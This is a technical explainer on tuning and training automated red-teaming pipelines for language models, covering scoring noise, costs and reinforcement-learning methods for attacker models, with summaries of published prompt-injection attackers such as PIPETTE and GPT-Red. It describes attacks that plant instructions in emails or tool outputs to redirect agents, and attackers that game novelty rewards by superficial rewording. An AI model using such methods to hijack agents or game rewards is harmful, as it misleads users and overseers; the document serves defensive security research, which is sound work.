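# Tuning automated red-teaming and evaluation pipelines when scores are noisy and costly

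## The pipeline, its settings and the cost of a score

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points before someone hostile does. Attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, are mostly text, such as a forbidden request in disguise, a long and persuasive conversation, or an instruction hidden in a document that an agent will later read. People wrote these attacks by hand at first, and many still do. But writing them by hand is slow and developers keep changing their models, so developers and outside researchers have automated much of the work. In an automated red-teaming pipeline, one language model writes the attacks, a second one (or a whole product built around it) receives them, and usually a third reads the response and decides whether the attack worked.

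Someone must choose the settings of such a pipeline, including which model writes the attacks, what strategy it follows, how many turns it gets and how strict the scoring is. An optimiser, meaning any procedure that tries out settings and moves towards those with better scores, can make these choices instead. But each score takes several model calls and costs money, the same settings score differently from one run to the next, and sometimes the score is wrong. Anyone who trusts the scores too much will spend the budget on settings that scored well only because of luck or the scoring model's mistakes.

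### One episode from start to finish

The attacker model is the language model that writes the test attacks, and the target is the model or system under test. The judge is the model, classifier or rule that decides whether an attack succeeded. An episode is one attack run against the target and scored once.

An episode starts with a goal, such as getting a bank's chatbot to reveal a customer's phone number. The attacker model reads the goal and writes a message, and the target replies. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker model reads each reply and writes another message until the attack works or the turns run out. At the end, the judge reads the goal and the conversation and returns a score.

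A five-turn attack takes eleven model calls: five to the attacker, five to the target and one to the judge at the end. If the judge scores every turn, so that a successful attack can stop early, five turns take fifteen calls. With three judges scoring every turn, they take twenty-five. If the target is an agent, it may call its own model several times within a turn to pick a tool, read the result and decide what to do next.

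*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this sort from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Its targets are guardrails, the filters on a language model's inputs and outputs. Each round begins with four goals. The attacker model writes twelve attacks for each goal, the target answers all 48, and a scorer gives each answer a compliance score between 0 and 1, where anything under 0.25 counts as a break. A training program then updates the attacker model. Fifty rounds make 2,400 episodes. The training program receives only the finished batch of attacks with their scores, and never calls the target or the scorer.

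The scorer there need not be a language model. To check whether an attack has extracted a hidden prompt, the team matches the reply against a collection of known prompts, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time. The team scores an empty reply or an unreadable judgement as full compliance and then removes it from the training batch, so that a crashed server is not counted as a successful attack.

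### Weights and choices

A configuration is one complete choice of the pipeline's settings. The settings include the attacker model's weights, which are the numbers in the network that determine what it writes. The bank's attacker model has 21 billion weights. Liu and colleagues leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights attached to the network, but even an adapter has far too many values to try one at a time.

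Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source auditing tool in which one AI agent, the auditor, probes a target model through invented scenarios. According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, create simulated tools, make up their results and roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge then rates the transcript on several scales from 0 to 1. The documentation of a later version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, gives a short list of what a user can set: the models that play auditor, target and judge, the maximum number of turns (20 in the example), whether rollback is on, whether a realism filter is on, which opening instructions to use and which scales the judge applies. Anthropic's first published run put 111 opening instructions to 14 models, which makes 1,554 pairings, not counting repeated runs or changes to the settings.

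Other systems built on language models have similar numbers of settings. *LLMSYS-HPOBench* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) profiled seven of them and found between 12 and 23 tunable settings in each. Of these, 5 to 8 belonged to the language model and the rest to other parts of the system. Measuring one configuration of such a system can take from tens of minutes to hours.

Weights and choices need different methods. A policy-gradient update is the usual method for the weights, and it makes high-scoring attacks more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Black-box optimisation can handle a dozen choices. It treats each configuration as a single point and uses only the scores of points already tried to pick the next one. A pipeline can use both methods. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten adapters, one for each of ten attack styles such as slang or role play,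 and then used a simple selection rule that learns from the target's responses which style to use.

The judge's threshold changes what counts as a success but does not change the attacks. If an optimiser tunes the threshold to maximise the judge's score, it will make the judge too lenient.

### The objective

The reward is the number that the optimiser tries to raise, usually the judge's score. The optimiser wants the configuration whose reward is highest on average, so the objective for a configuration c is an expected value:

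R(c) = E[ J(g, y) ]

Here g is a goal drawn from a population of goals, a is the attack that the attacker model writes for g under configuration c, y is the target's response to a, and J(g, y) is the judge's decision, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expectation E averages over the random draw of goal, attack and response, and also over the judge's decision if the judge is a language model.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets the problem up in much the same way and adds the symbol s for the true success criterion, which is the verdict of an ideal expert who applies the policy correctly. A red team wants to know the average of s but can compute only the average of J, so an optimiser works on J.

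The formula also leaves open what to count. The attack success rate can mean the share of episodes that succeed or the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses to choose from for each goal, while the other had one. If each try at a goal has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time.

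This matters for tuning because the two counts can favour different configurations. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the target's sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The share of single responses that counted as successes stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. So someone who tunes for "at least one success" may find a configuration that does little more than make repeated tries more varied. The success rates below are shares of episodes unless stated otherwise.

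### Why there is no gradient

Engineers train neural networks with gradients. A gradient shows, for each adjustable number, which direction of change would raise the objective and how steeply. To compute one for R(c) through the target, the engineer would need the target's weights and a smooth path from the attack to the score. Commercial targets return text, and their weights are private. The path isn't smooth either, because the target picks its words one at a time with some randomness and may call a tool, and the judge then returns a yes or no. A tiny change in a setting therefore either leaves the verdict on a given run unchanged or flips it.

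Researchers who have a target's weights can use gradients to craft prompts, and Ziakas and colleagues call this white-box access. Gray-box methods use the target's word probabilities, and black-box methods use only its responses. A policy-gradient update still works with black-box access because it needs only the gradient of the attacker model's own word probabilities and a numerical score from running the target and the judge.

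People who test cars and aircraft already face these problems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers a large body of work that runs a vehicle or a collision-avoidance system in simulation and searches for disturbances that make it fail. Testers in that field may look for any failure, the most likely failure, or the probability of failure, and in mature systems failures can be extremely rare. They have two advantages that red teams mostly lack. First, a simulator can report the miss distance between two aircraft, so near misses can guide the search towards a failure, whereas a flat refusal from a chatbot provides very little guidance. Second, they can check whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other without using a language model as a judge.

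### What a score costs

Published costs vary widely. *AMT-X* (2026) reports an average of $0.067 per multi-turn attack, with $0.020 for the attacker model, $0.046 for the target and no separate entry for the judge. *AutoRISE* (2026) used three judges to score every sample, and judging accounted for 54% to 72% of its spending. Its two runs cost $115.85 in total. Cutting judge costs may therefore save a lot or very little, depending on how the pipeline uses the judge.

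The choice of attacking model matters even more. *AIRTBench* (2025) had language models attempt red-teaming challenges on their own, and the average run cost $0.13 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $6.70 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also had the highest success rate. Failed runs cost more, up to $133.35, while successful runs typically stayed under about $6, presumably because an agent stops once it finds the answer and otherwise keeps going. When successes are rare, nearly every run is therefore one of the expensive ones.

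A spending cap is the obvious way to make the bill predictable. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, aborted any run that exceeded its budget and counted it as a failure. But the cap is one more setting to choose, and a tight one will fail some runs that would have succeeded with more budget. The paper's dollar figures, like most such figures, leave out servers, storage and human analysts' time.

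Training an attacker model's weights takes many episodes. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) gives 10,000 target queries as an example of what reinforcement learning typically needs, which would cost more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5. Training the attacker in *AutoPI* (2026) took about 90,000 target calls over three stages, including the tests between stages.

An invented pipeline makes the arithmetic concrete. None of its numbers come from a real system.

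| The invented pipeline | |
|---|---|
| Price of an episode | $0.50 |
| Budget | 10,000 episodes ($5,000) |
| True success rate, as a share of episodes | 4% |
| False positive rate of the judge (ρ0) | 5% |
| False negative rate of the judge (ρ1) | 20% |
| Between-goal variance | 0.01 |
| Within-goal variance | 0.0284 |

The false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attacks that it labels as failures. The 4% is for the configuration used before any tuning.

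### Noise and error

The same configuration will score differently on two runs. The runs sample different goals, the attacker model writes different attacks, the target words its replies differently, and the same borderline reply may be graded yes one time and no the next. All of this is random noise, and averaging over more episodes and goals reduces it.

Running more episodes makes the average score more precise but does not reduce a judge's systematic errors. If a judge scores a long, detailed, harmless answer as a successful attack, it is as likely to do so on the ten-thousandth episode as on the first. In the invented pipeline, the average score settles, after enough episodes, at 8% (0.80 × 4% from real successes plus 0.05 × 96% from failures), twice the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues use statisticians' terms for these problems, describing random noise as a matter of reliability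 and systematic error as a matter of validity.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured something close to the share of error that more data won't remove. He had three judge models rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark and split up the variance of the average rating. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of it, and disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt hardly mattered. In his safety and political-ideology examples, the standard errors usually reported were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that include this kind of variation. The gap grows as items are added, because the reported error keeps shrinking while the differences between judges remain. Messing's figures cannot show how often the judges were right, because his method measures only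 disagreement, and judges that share a blind spot will agree even when they are wrong.

### The variance of an average score

The random part has a simple formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score in two. Between-goal variance comes from the goals themselves: some are easy for the attacker model and some are hopeless. Within-goal variance comes from the same goal turning out differently on different attempts. With equal numbers of episodes per goal,

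variance of the average = between-goal variance / number of goals + within-goal variance / number of episodes

The standard error is the square root of this, and a 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors either way.

In the invented pipeline, the two variances add up to 0.0384, which is 0.04 × 0.96, the variance of any yes-or-no outcome with a 4% chance of yes. In one population that fits these numbers, attempts succeed 29% of the time on about 14% of goals and never on the rest. With ten attempts per goal, about 14% of the goals in that population would show at least one success, compared with 34% if every goal had the same 4% chance.

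Suppose we can run 400 episodes, at a cost of $200, and the judge is perfect. Running 40 goals ten times each gives a variance of 0.01/40 + 0.0284/400 = 0.000321, or a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Running 400 goals once each gives 0.01/400 + 0.0284/400 = 0.000096, or a standard error of 1.0 point, which is nearly twice as precise for the same money. With only 40 goals, more repeats could never bring the standard error below 1.6 points, because they don't reduce the between-goal term.

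The 40 goals are enough if the team cares only about those goals. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction for AI tests in general, separating accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. For a fixed list, the between-goal term disappears, and running the 40 goals ten times each gives a standard error of 0.8 points. That figure suits a team checking whether a patch closed 40 known holes, but not a team that tunes an attacker on 40 goals and expects it to do well on new ones.

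Goals written in families are not independent, so forty rewordings of ten requests behave more like ten goals than forty. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when it accounted for the grouping by passage as when it treated the questions as independent. Miller also advises against lowering the target's temperature to reduce noise, because this changes how the target behaves and may only move the variance from within goals, where repeated runs reduce it, to between goals, where they don't. In one of his worked examples, the between-question variance tripled.

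### Telling 4% from 8%

A tuner rarely needs to know a success rate for its own sake. It needs to know whether one configuration beats another. Say the current one succeeds in 4% of episodes and a rival in 8%, a doubling that any red team would be glad to find. Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of episodes that each configuration needs, if every episode uses a fresh goal and the judge makes no mistakes:

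n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0384 + 0.0736) / 0.04² ≈ 549

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the accepted risk of declaring a difference between two equally good configurations. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The variance of a single outcome is 0.0384 at 4% and 0.0736 at 8%, and the gap to detect is 0.04.

So each configuration takes about 550 episodes, or $275. The budget of 10,000 episodes covers 18 configurations at that precision, which is not many for a pipeline with a dozen settings. Detecting smaller improvements takes far more episodes: telling 4% from 6% takes about 1,860 per configuration, so the budget covers only five configurations.

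Running both configurations on the same goals helps somewhat. If they tend to succeed and fail on the same goals, much of the between-goal variance cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that combining this with averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4 on a set of 164 programming problems. The invented pipeline gains less. Even if both configurations had a between-goal variance of 0.01 and it cancelled completely, each would still need about 450 episodes, because at low success rates most of the variance comes from chance in whether a single attempt works.

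## Training the attacker with policy gradients

Policy-gradient updates are the usual way to train the attacker model's weights. They are a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. The policy is the rule that gives each choice its probability, and a policy gradient is an estimate of how to change the policy to increase expected reward.

### An estimate that needs only scores

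Write π_θ(a) for the probability that a policy with adjustable numbers θ makes choice a, and r for the reward of the episode that follows. The expected reward is an average over all the choices, weighted by how often the policy makes them:

V(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) · E[r | a]

Changing θ changes how often the policy picks an attack. It doesn't change how well that attack does, because E[r | a] depends only on the target and the judge. So the gradient acts on the first factor alone:

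∇V(θ) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a) · E[r | a]

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible attack. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π_θ(a) = π_θ(a) · ∇log π_θ(a), and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own choices:

∇V(θ) = E[ r · ∇log π_θ(a) ]

This is the REINFORCE estimator. Each update samples a choice, runs the episode, multiplies the reward r by the gradient of the choice's log-probability, and moves θ a small step in the resulting direction. The target and the judge affect the update only through r, so black-box access to them is enough.

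We can also subtract a baseline b from the reward and use (r − b) · ∇log π_θ(a). The subtracted term averages to b · ∇Σ_a π_θ(a), which is zero because probabilities add up to 1. The estimate therefore stays correct on average, and a good baseline reduces its variance. The difference r − b is the advantage, which measures how much better a choice did than expected.

When the policy is the attacker model, each choice is a whole attack. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of an attack is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which ordinary training software can differentiate. But the episode returns one reward for the whole text, so training makes every part of a successful attack more probable, including sentences that had nothing to do with the success.

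### Choosing the number of turns

The same estimator can tune the pipeline's settings. The policy is then a small table of probabilities, and the attacker model's weights don't need to change.

Suppose the team running the invented pipeline is choosing among three turn counts. It gives each one a preference θ_k, initially zero, and converts the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula, π_k = exp(θ_k) / Σ_j exp(θ_j). Each turn count therefore starts with probability 1/3. The baseline is 0.08, the average score the judge gives in this pipeline, and the step size is 0.5. The team draws the third turn count, runs one episode and gets a score of 1.

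The advantage is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. For this formula, the gradient of log π_3 is 1 − 1/3 for the third preference and −1/3 for each of the other two. So the third preference rises by 0.5 × 0.92 × 2/3 = 0.307 and the others fall by 0.153. The new probability of the third turn count is

exp(0.307) / (exp(0.307) + 2 · exp(−0.153)) ≈ 0.44

One score, which may have been luck or the judge's mistake, has moved the third turn count's probability from 33% to 44%. A score of 0 would have moved it only to 32%, because the advantage would have been −0.08. Undoing that one success would take about a dozen failures with the same turn count. An 8% success rate also produces about a dozen failures per success, so if the three turn counts are equally good, the updates cancel out on average. The probabilities still drift randomly, and a smaller step size reduces the drift but slows learning.

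This approach handles many settings well. Twelve settings with three options each have 531,441 combinations, but a separate table for each setting needs only 36 preferences. However, separate tables can't represent options that work only in combination, such as a long conversation that helps with one strategy but wastes money with the rest.

### From a critic to a group

A single baseline of 0.08 is crude because goals differ in difficulty. In the population described earlier, attempts succeed 29% of the time on about one goal in seven and never on the others. With a single baseline, the attacker model gets the same credit for succeeding on an easy goal as on a hard one.

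Actor-critic methods deal with this by training a second network, the critic, to predict the reward for each goal. The advantage is then the reward minus the critic's prediction. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the best-known method of this kind for language models. It also reuses each batch of episodes for several updates, which saves money but causes a problem: after the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the attacks. PPO corrects for the mismatch with the ratio w = π_θ(a) / π_old(a), and it maximises

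E[ min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

where A is the advantage and clip() holds w within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a successful choice earns nothing more once its probability has risen 20% above its old value. In a language model, the software applies this to each token. The limit keeps a few lucky episodes from dragging the policy a long way before anyone has collected new data.

The critic is expensive, though. It is often a network as large as the attacker model, and it has to learn from the same scarce scores. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without it. The attacker model writes several attacks for the same goal, and their average reward serves as the baseline. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of training attackers and defenders for AI agents, give the advantage as

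A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attack in twelve succeeds, its advantage is 3.3 and each failure gets −0.3. If six of the twelve succeed, each success gets only 1, so successes on hard goals count for more. If all twelve get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the whole group teaches the attacker model nothing.

### The bank's loop

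The training loop at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia runs 48 episodes a round and uses a simplified form of GRPO. A goal generator writes four goals with success criteria. Early goals spell out much of what the attacker model should try, and the loop releases vaguer ones as successes accumulate. The attacker model began as a version of OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b with its refusals largely removed, because a model that declines to write attacks produces nothing to score.

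Each of the twelve attacks on a goal gets a compliance score c, and its reward is r = 1 − c. Because the judge's score is graded, an attack that draws a partial answer gets a higher reward than one that draws a flat refusal, even though neither counts as a break. Liu and colleagues also describe a version for products that filter incoming messages. In that version, a blocked attack gets zero reward and the loop skips the judge, while an attack that passes the filter can get a partial reward even if the target then refuses. The published runs don't use this version because their targets filter outputs instead.

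The loop then drops crashed episodes from the batch, along with near-duplicates, which it finds with MinHash, a fast way of estimating how much text two documents share. It also drops any group that has become too small or whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001.

For the rest, the loop computes

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

The added 0.1 keeps trivial differences in reward from producing large advantages. In a group with eleven rewards of 0 and one of 0.02, the attack that scored 0.02 would get an advantage of 3.3 without the 0.1, the same as a clean break among eleven refusals. With the 0.1, that attack gets 0.17 and the clean break gets 2.4. The loop also clips advantages to between −4 and 4, but this has no effect in a group of twelve because no standardised score can exceed √11, or about 3.3.

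The update minimises

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_i A_i · (mean log-probability of the tokens in attack i) + 0.02 · KL

where N is the number of attacks left in the batch. Taking the mean over tokens, where plain REINFORCE would take the sum, stops long attacks from pulling harder on the weights than short ones. There is no PPO ratio. The trainer goes through each batch once, then throws it away and collects a new one, so the policy has little time to drift from the one that wrote the attacks.

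The KL term penalizes the attacker model for straying from the original model. Without a restraint like this, the attacker can drift into text that scores well but no longer reads like language. For each token, let δ be the log-probability under the original model minus the log-probability under the trained one. The penalty is e^δ − δ − 1, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If training has made a token twice as probable, the penalty is 0.19 before it is multiplied by the weight of 0.02. The team doesn't need to store a separate copy of the original model, because switching the adapter off restores it. After each update, the loop merges the adapter into the attacker model's weights and loads the result for the next round.

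*PIPETTE* uses 250 steps, with 12 pairs of tasks per step and 6 attacks on each pair, which implies 18,000 episodes, compared with 2,400 for the bank's fifty rounds. Both totals are calculated from published settings, and fewer episodes reach the update if the loop discards some. At the invented pipeline's price of $0.50 an episode, the bank's run would cost $1,200, which fits the $5,000 budget, while the *PIPETTE* run would cost $9,000.

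We can't tell from this whether 2,400 episodes are enough, because Liu and colleagues focus mainly on whether the rewards are right and publish no success rates for the attacker model before and after training. Their loop shows that a company can run this kind of training on a modest number of episodes, but not that the attacker model got much better.

### Repeating what works

The expected reward V(θ) is highest when the attacker model uses its most reliable attack every time, and it includes no credit for finding a second one. Training can therefore narrow the model to a single attack, which researchers call mode collapse. A red team wants to find as many different weaknesses as possible, so an attacker model that maximizes V(θ) can be nearly useless after its first discovery.

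*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) set up the basic arrangement of attacker, target and evaluator. The simplest version, described in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski et al., 2026), generates many attacks and keeps the ones that work. More elaborate versions use the evaluator's verdicts to train the attacker model, including by reinforcement learning. *Curiosity-driven red-teaming for large language models* (Hong et al., 2024) adds an extra reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones.

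In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first generate a varied set of goals, then train the attacker model to achieve those goals effectively. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which summarises this work, earlier systems tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce a range of novel attacks that didn't work. Generating the goals first ensures that the attacks aim at different things, but the attacker model can still use the same trick on all of them.

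A reward for novelty also requires a measure of novelty, which the attacker model can exploit. He et al. examined two recent attackers for prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads. One of them, RL-Hammer, can earn extra reward for attacks whose wording or overall meaning differs from the others in the group. Its developers found that the attacker model earned the bonus by changing upper and lower case, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text in front, without changing the underlying strategy. The other, PISmith, gets a bonus for keeping its word choices random, but the bonus shrinks once the average reward passes a threshold, so the attacker model has less incentive to explore once it has found something that works.

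*PIPETTE* rewards new strategies instead of new wording. Each time an attack succeeds, a small language model writes a short description of how the attack redirected the agent, leaving out the particulars of the task. Every 25 steps, the system boils these descriptions down to 32 recurring components. For a new attack, another language model rates how fully the known components explain it, and the system rescales the rating to an explainability score ES between 0 and 1. The reward is

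r_cov = (1 if the attack succeeded, otherwise 0) · (1 − ES)

Failed attacks get zero coverage reward, so the attacker model can't earn it by writing strange text that accomplishes nothing. Returning to an earlier strategy doesn't earn it either, because the system keeps old descriptions when it rebuilds the list. The system standardises each kind of reward separately within the group before adding them, with weights of 1 for success, 0.5 for coverage and 0.25 for correct format. If it added the raw rewards first, the all-or-nothing success reward could outweigh the smaller differences in coverage.

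To test whether this matters, He and colleagues collected the successful attacks from each of the three attackers, trained an agent to resist them, and attacked the agent with three unfamiliar methods. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, one of the two models they used. The episode counts are calculated from the batch sizes and the 250 steps.

| Attacker | Training episodes | Training tasks broken at least once | Worst attack success rate after hardening by reinforcement learning | Same, after hardening by imitation |
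|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 32,000 | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 16,000 | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| *PIPETTE* | 18,000 | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |

In the last two columns, the rate is the share of 40 test tasks on which the most successful of the three methods broke the agent, so lower is better. PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, yet training the agent on PISmith's attacks left it more vulnerable than training on RL-Hammer's in one case and about as vulnerable in the other. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so the difference between 15.0% and 12.5% is one task, and the 20-point difference is eight. The evidence for *PIPETTE* is better, because it had the lowest rate under both kinds of hardening on both models, with 10% and 5% on the second model, Llama-8B.

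It is less clear from the experiment why the new attacks make better training material. The three attackers also differed in how many attacks they collected and how they sampled them, and nobody has checked the model that rates coverage against human judgement. He and colleagues say they haven't shown that poor coverage is the only cause. One could therefore still doubt that the 32 components caused the improvement.

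Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter catches repeated phrasing but not repeated goals, and that one successful tactic can crowd out other tactics.

### An attacker for goals it has never seen

The attackers above each learn one kind of task. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted an attacker that could pursue a new goal, stated in plain language, without further training. They started from Qwen3-8B with its safety training intact.

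A much larger model prepared the training material. For each goal, it wrote specific examples, suggested ways to disguise the request and drew up a scoring rubric. Combining the examples and the disguises gave 36,220 training prompts. The attacker model wrote five attacks for each prompt, and a judge applied the rubric to the target's replies. A badly formatted output earned −0.2, a well-formatted failure earned 0 and a success earned 1. (An appendix gives 0.2 for a success in some of the runs. Standardising within the group makes this matter less than it seems: if all five outputs are well formatted, the advantages are the same either way.)

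One pass through the prompts therefore takes about 181,000 attacks, and the best version made three passes, for a total of about 543,000. Even one pass takes ten times the *PIPETTE* total and 75 times the bank's. Such volumes are practical only when the team runs the targets and judges itself. Each pass took about 15 hours on 16 H100 processors, eight for training and eight for serving the judge.

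The success rate, averaged over goals, rose from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, and from 20.9% to 29.4% on goals held out from training. Scoring explains part of the difference. A language model with a rubric judged the familiar kinds of goal, much as in training, while programs from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, judged the held-out goals by checking for specific patterns. For some held-out goals, the success rate was zero with or without training because the preparation step had rewritten the goal into something the program didn't check for. So the 8.5-point gain probably understates what the attacker model learned, while the 51-point gain may include some skill at satisfying rubrics.

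Padmakumar and colleagues also chose the best version by its success on familiar goals, which may not identify the best attacker for new ones. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. For some new goals, success peaked before the third pass, which suggests that the attacker model was by then specialising in the goals it had been trained on. Developing an attacker for unfamiliar goals therefore requires one set of held-out goals for choosing the version and another for the final test.

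Training also made successful attacks slightly more alike, on average, than those from the untrained model. Padmakumar and colleagues tried rewarding attacks that differed from a reference set written before training. In one configuration, this led to more varied attacks, more success on new goals, and slightly less success on familiar ones. In the configuration that had been best without this reward, training collapsed and the attacker model became nearly useless. They couldn't explain the collapse, and they lacked the computing power to run each configuration more than once, so we don't know whether the diversity reward or bad luck caused it.

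### OpenAI's attackers

The largest training runs have taken place inside OpenAI, and almost everything that outsiders know about them comes from the company.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The agent reads pages and emails and can click, type and send messages for the user. The attacker model learns to plant instructions that make the agent do something harmful. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

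A plain policy gradient gives the attacker model one number per episode. OpenAI's attacker model also gets feedback while it is composing an attack. It can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the target agent on it and returns the agent's actions and reasoning, including reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. The attacker model can then revise the draft and repeat the process several times before choosing a final attack. These revisions should make each score more informative, but each score also takes more compute, because every draft requires another run of the target. Outsiders can't copy the method exactly, since they don't see the hidden reasoning.

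OpenAI gives three reasons for using reinforcement learning: the harmful tasks take many steps and succeed only at the end, which suits a method that needs just a final score; the attacker model improves whenever it is built on a better base model; and the company can spend more computing power to search harder. OpenAI says the attacker can steer an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that neither the company's human red team nor outside reports had found. OpenAI publishes no success rates, episode counts or computing costs, so the only evidence that the method works is a few examples and OpenAI's own account.

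Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described GPT-Red, an attacker model that the company trained by self-play against a group of defender models training at the same time. GPT-Red earns reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so a defender can't win by refusing to do anything. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, an email or a tool's output, and what counts as success. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker began as a model with no training in hacking.

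The derivation above assumed that a given attack works equally well throughout training. In self-play the defenders also learn, so an attack that worked last week may earn nothing this week. Each update still uses a fair estimate of the gradient against the current defenders, but the attacker has to keep finding new attacks to earn reward. OpenAI says that this pushes GPT-Red towards stronger and more varied attacks. If so, self-play would deal with repetition without a separate reward for novelty. The method needs defenders that still lose sometimes. He et al., who trained their attacker against a fixed target, suspected that a second round against the hardened agent might produce too few successes to learn from.

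*GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) compares the computing power used for training with that of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs and calls this the largest documented safety training run. It gives no absolute figure, so outsiders can't compare its scale with the bank's 2,400 episodes or NVIDIA's half a million.

The results are impressive if they hold up. In a copy of a published prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It had not trained on these scenarios. After practising on a simulation, it also got an Andon Labs AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel a customer's order. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and says the new model's general abilities didn't suffer.

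I would not put much weight on the ratio of 84 to 13, however.

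## Rare successes and the variance of the gradient

Few red teams could match the computing power behind GPT-Red. For a team with $5,000 to spend, the more basic problem is that its attacker model may succeed so rarely that most episodes have no effect on the weights. Judge errors complicate this further, so we assume for now that the judge is always right and that scores vary only by chance.

### Groups with nothing to compare

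As the GRPO formula shows, a group of attacks that all get the same reward teaches the attacker model nothing. To see how often this happens, suppose each of the K attacks on a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K then succeed with probability p^K and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The share of informative groups, meaning those with at least one success and one failure, is therefore

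1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

For groups of twelve, the size the bank uses, this is 39% at p = 4% and 11% at p = 1%. The problem also arises outside red teaming. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of training with automatic checkers, notes that equal-reward groups are common even when the checker is correct.

A group of twelve costs $6 in the invented pipeline, so getting one informative group costs about $15.50 on average at a 4% success rate and $53 at 1%. The bank's loop runs four groups a round, for $24. With all-or-nothing rewards and a 1% success rate, 62% of rounds would contain no informative group, and the money spent on them would be wasted.

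Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume all goals are equally hard. In the population described earlier, attempts succeed 29% of the time on about 14% of goals and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 4%, but only 14% of groups are informative, and each one costs $44. The formula is concave in p, so for a given average success rate, any variation between goals lowers the share of informative groups.

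### What a baseline can do

Subtracting a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as shown above. The same proof covers any baseline that doesn't depend on the attack it applies to. If b_i is the baseline for attack a_i on some goal, and the two are independent, then

E[ b_i · ∇log π_θ(a_i) ] = E[b_i] · E[ ∇log π_θ(a_i) ] = E[b_i] · ∇Σ_a π_θ(a) = 0

The group average doesn't meet the independence condition, because it includes the reward of attack i itself. The leave-one-out baseline, the average of the other K − 1 rewards, does meet it. In practice the difference is small. The attack's own reward has weight 1/K in the group average, so subtracting the average removes 1/K of the expected gradient. With K = 12, the expected gradient is about 8% too short but points in the right direction, and a slightly larger step makes up for it.

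A rough measure of how much noise a baseline removes is how far it lowers the average square of the number that multiplies ∇log π_θ(a). With no baseline, this is the average of r², which is 0.04 in the invented pipeline. A single baseline of 0.04 lowers it to 0.0384. A perfect baseline for each goal would lower it to 0.0284, the within-goal variance. A leave-one-out baseline from eleven other attacks lowers it to 0.031, which is less than a quarter below the figure with no baseline. At a 50% success rate, a baseline would cut the figure in half.

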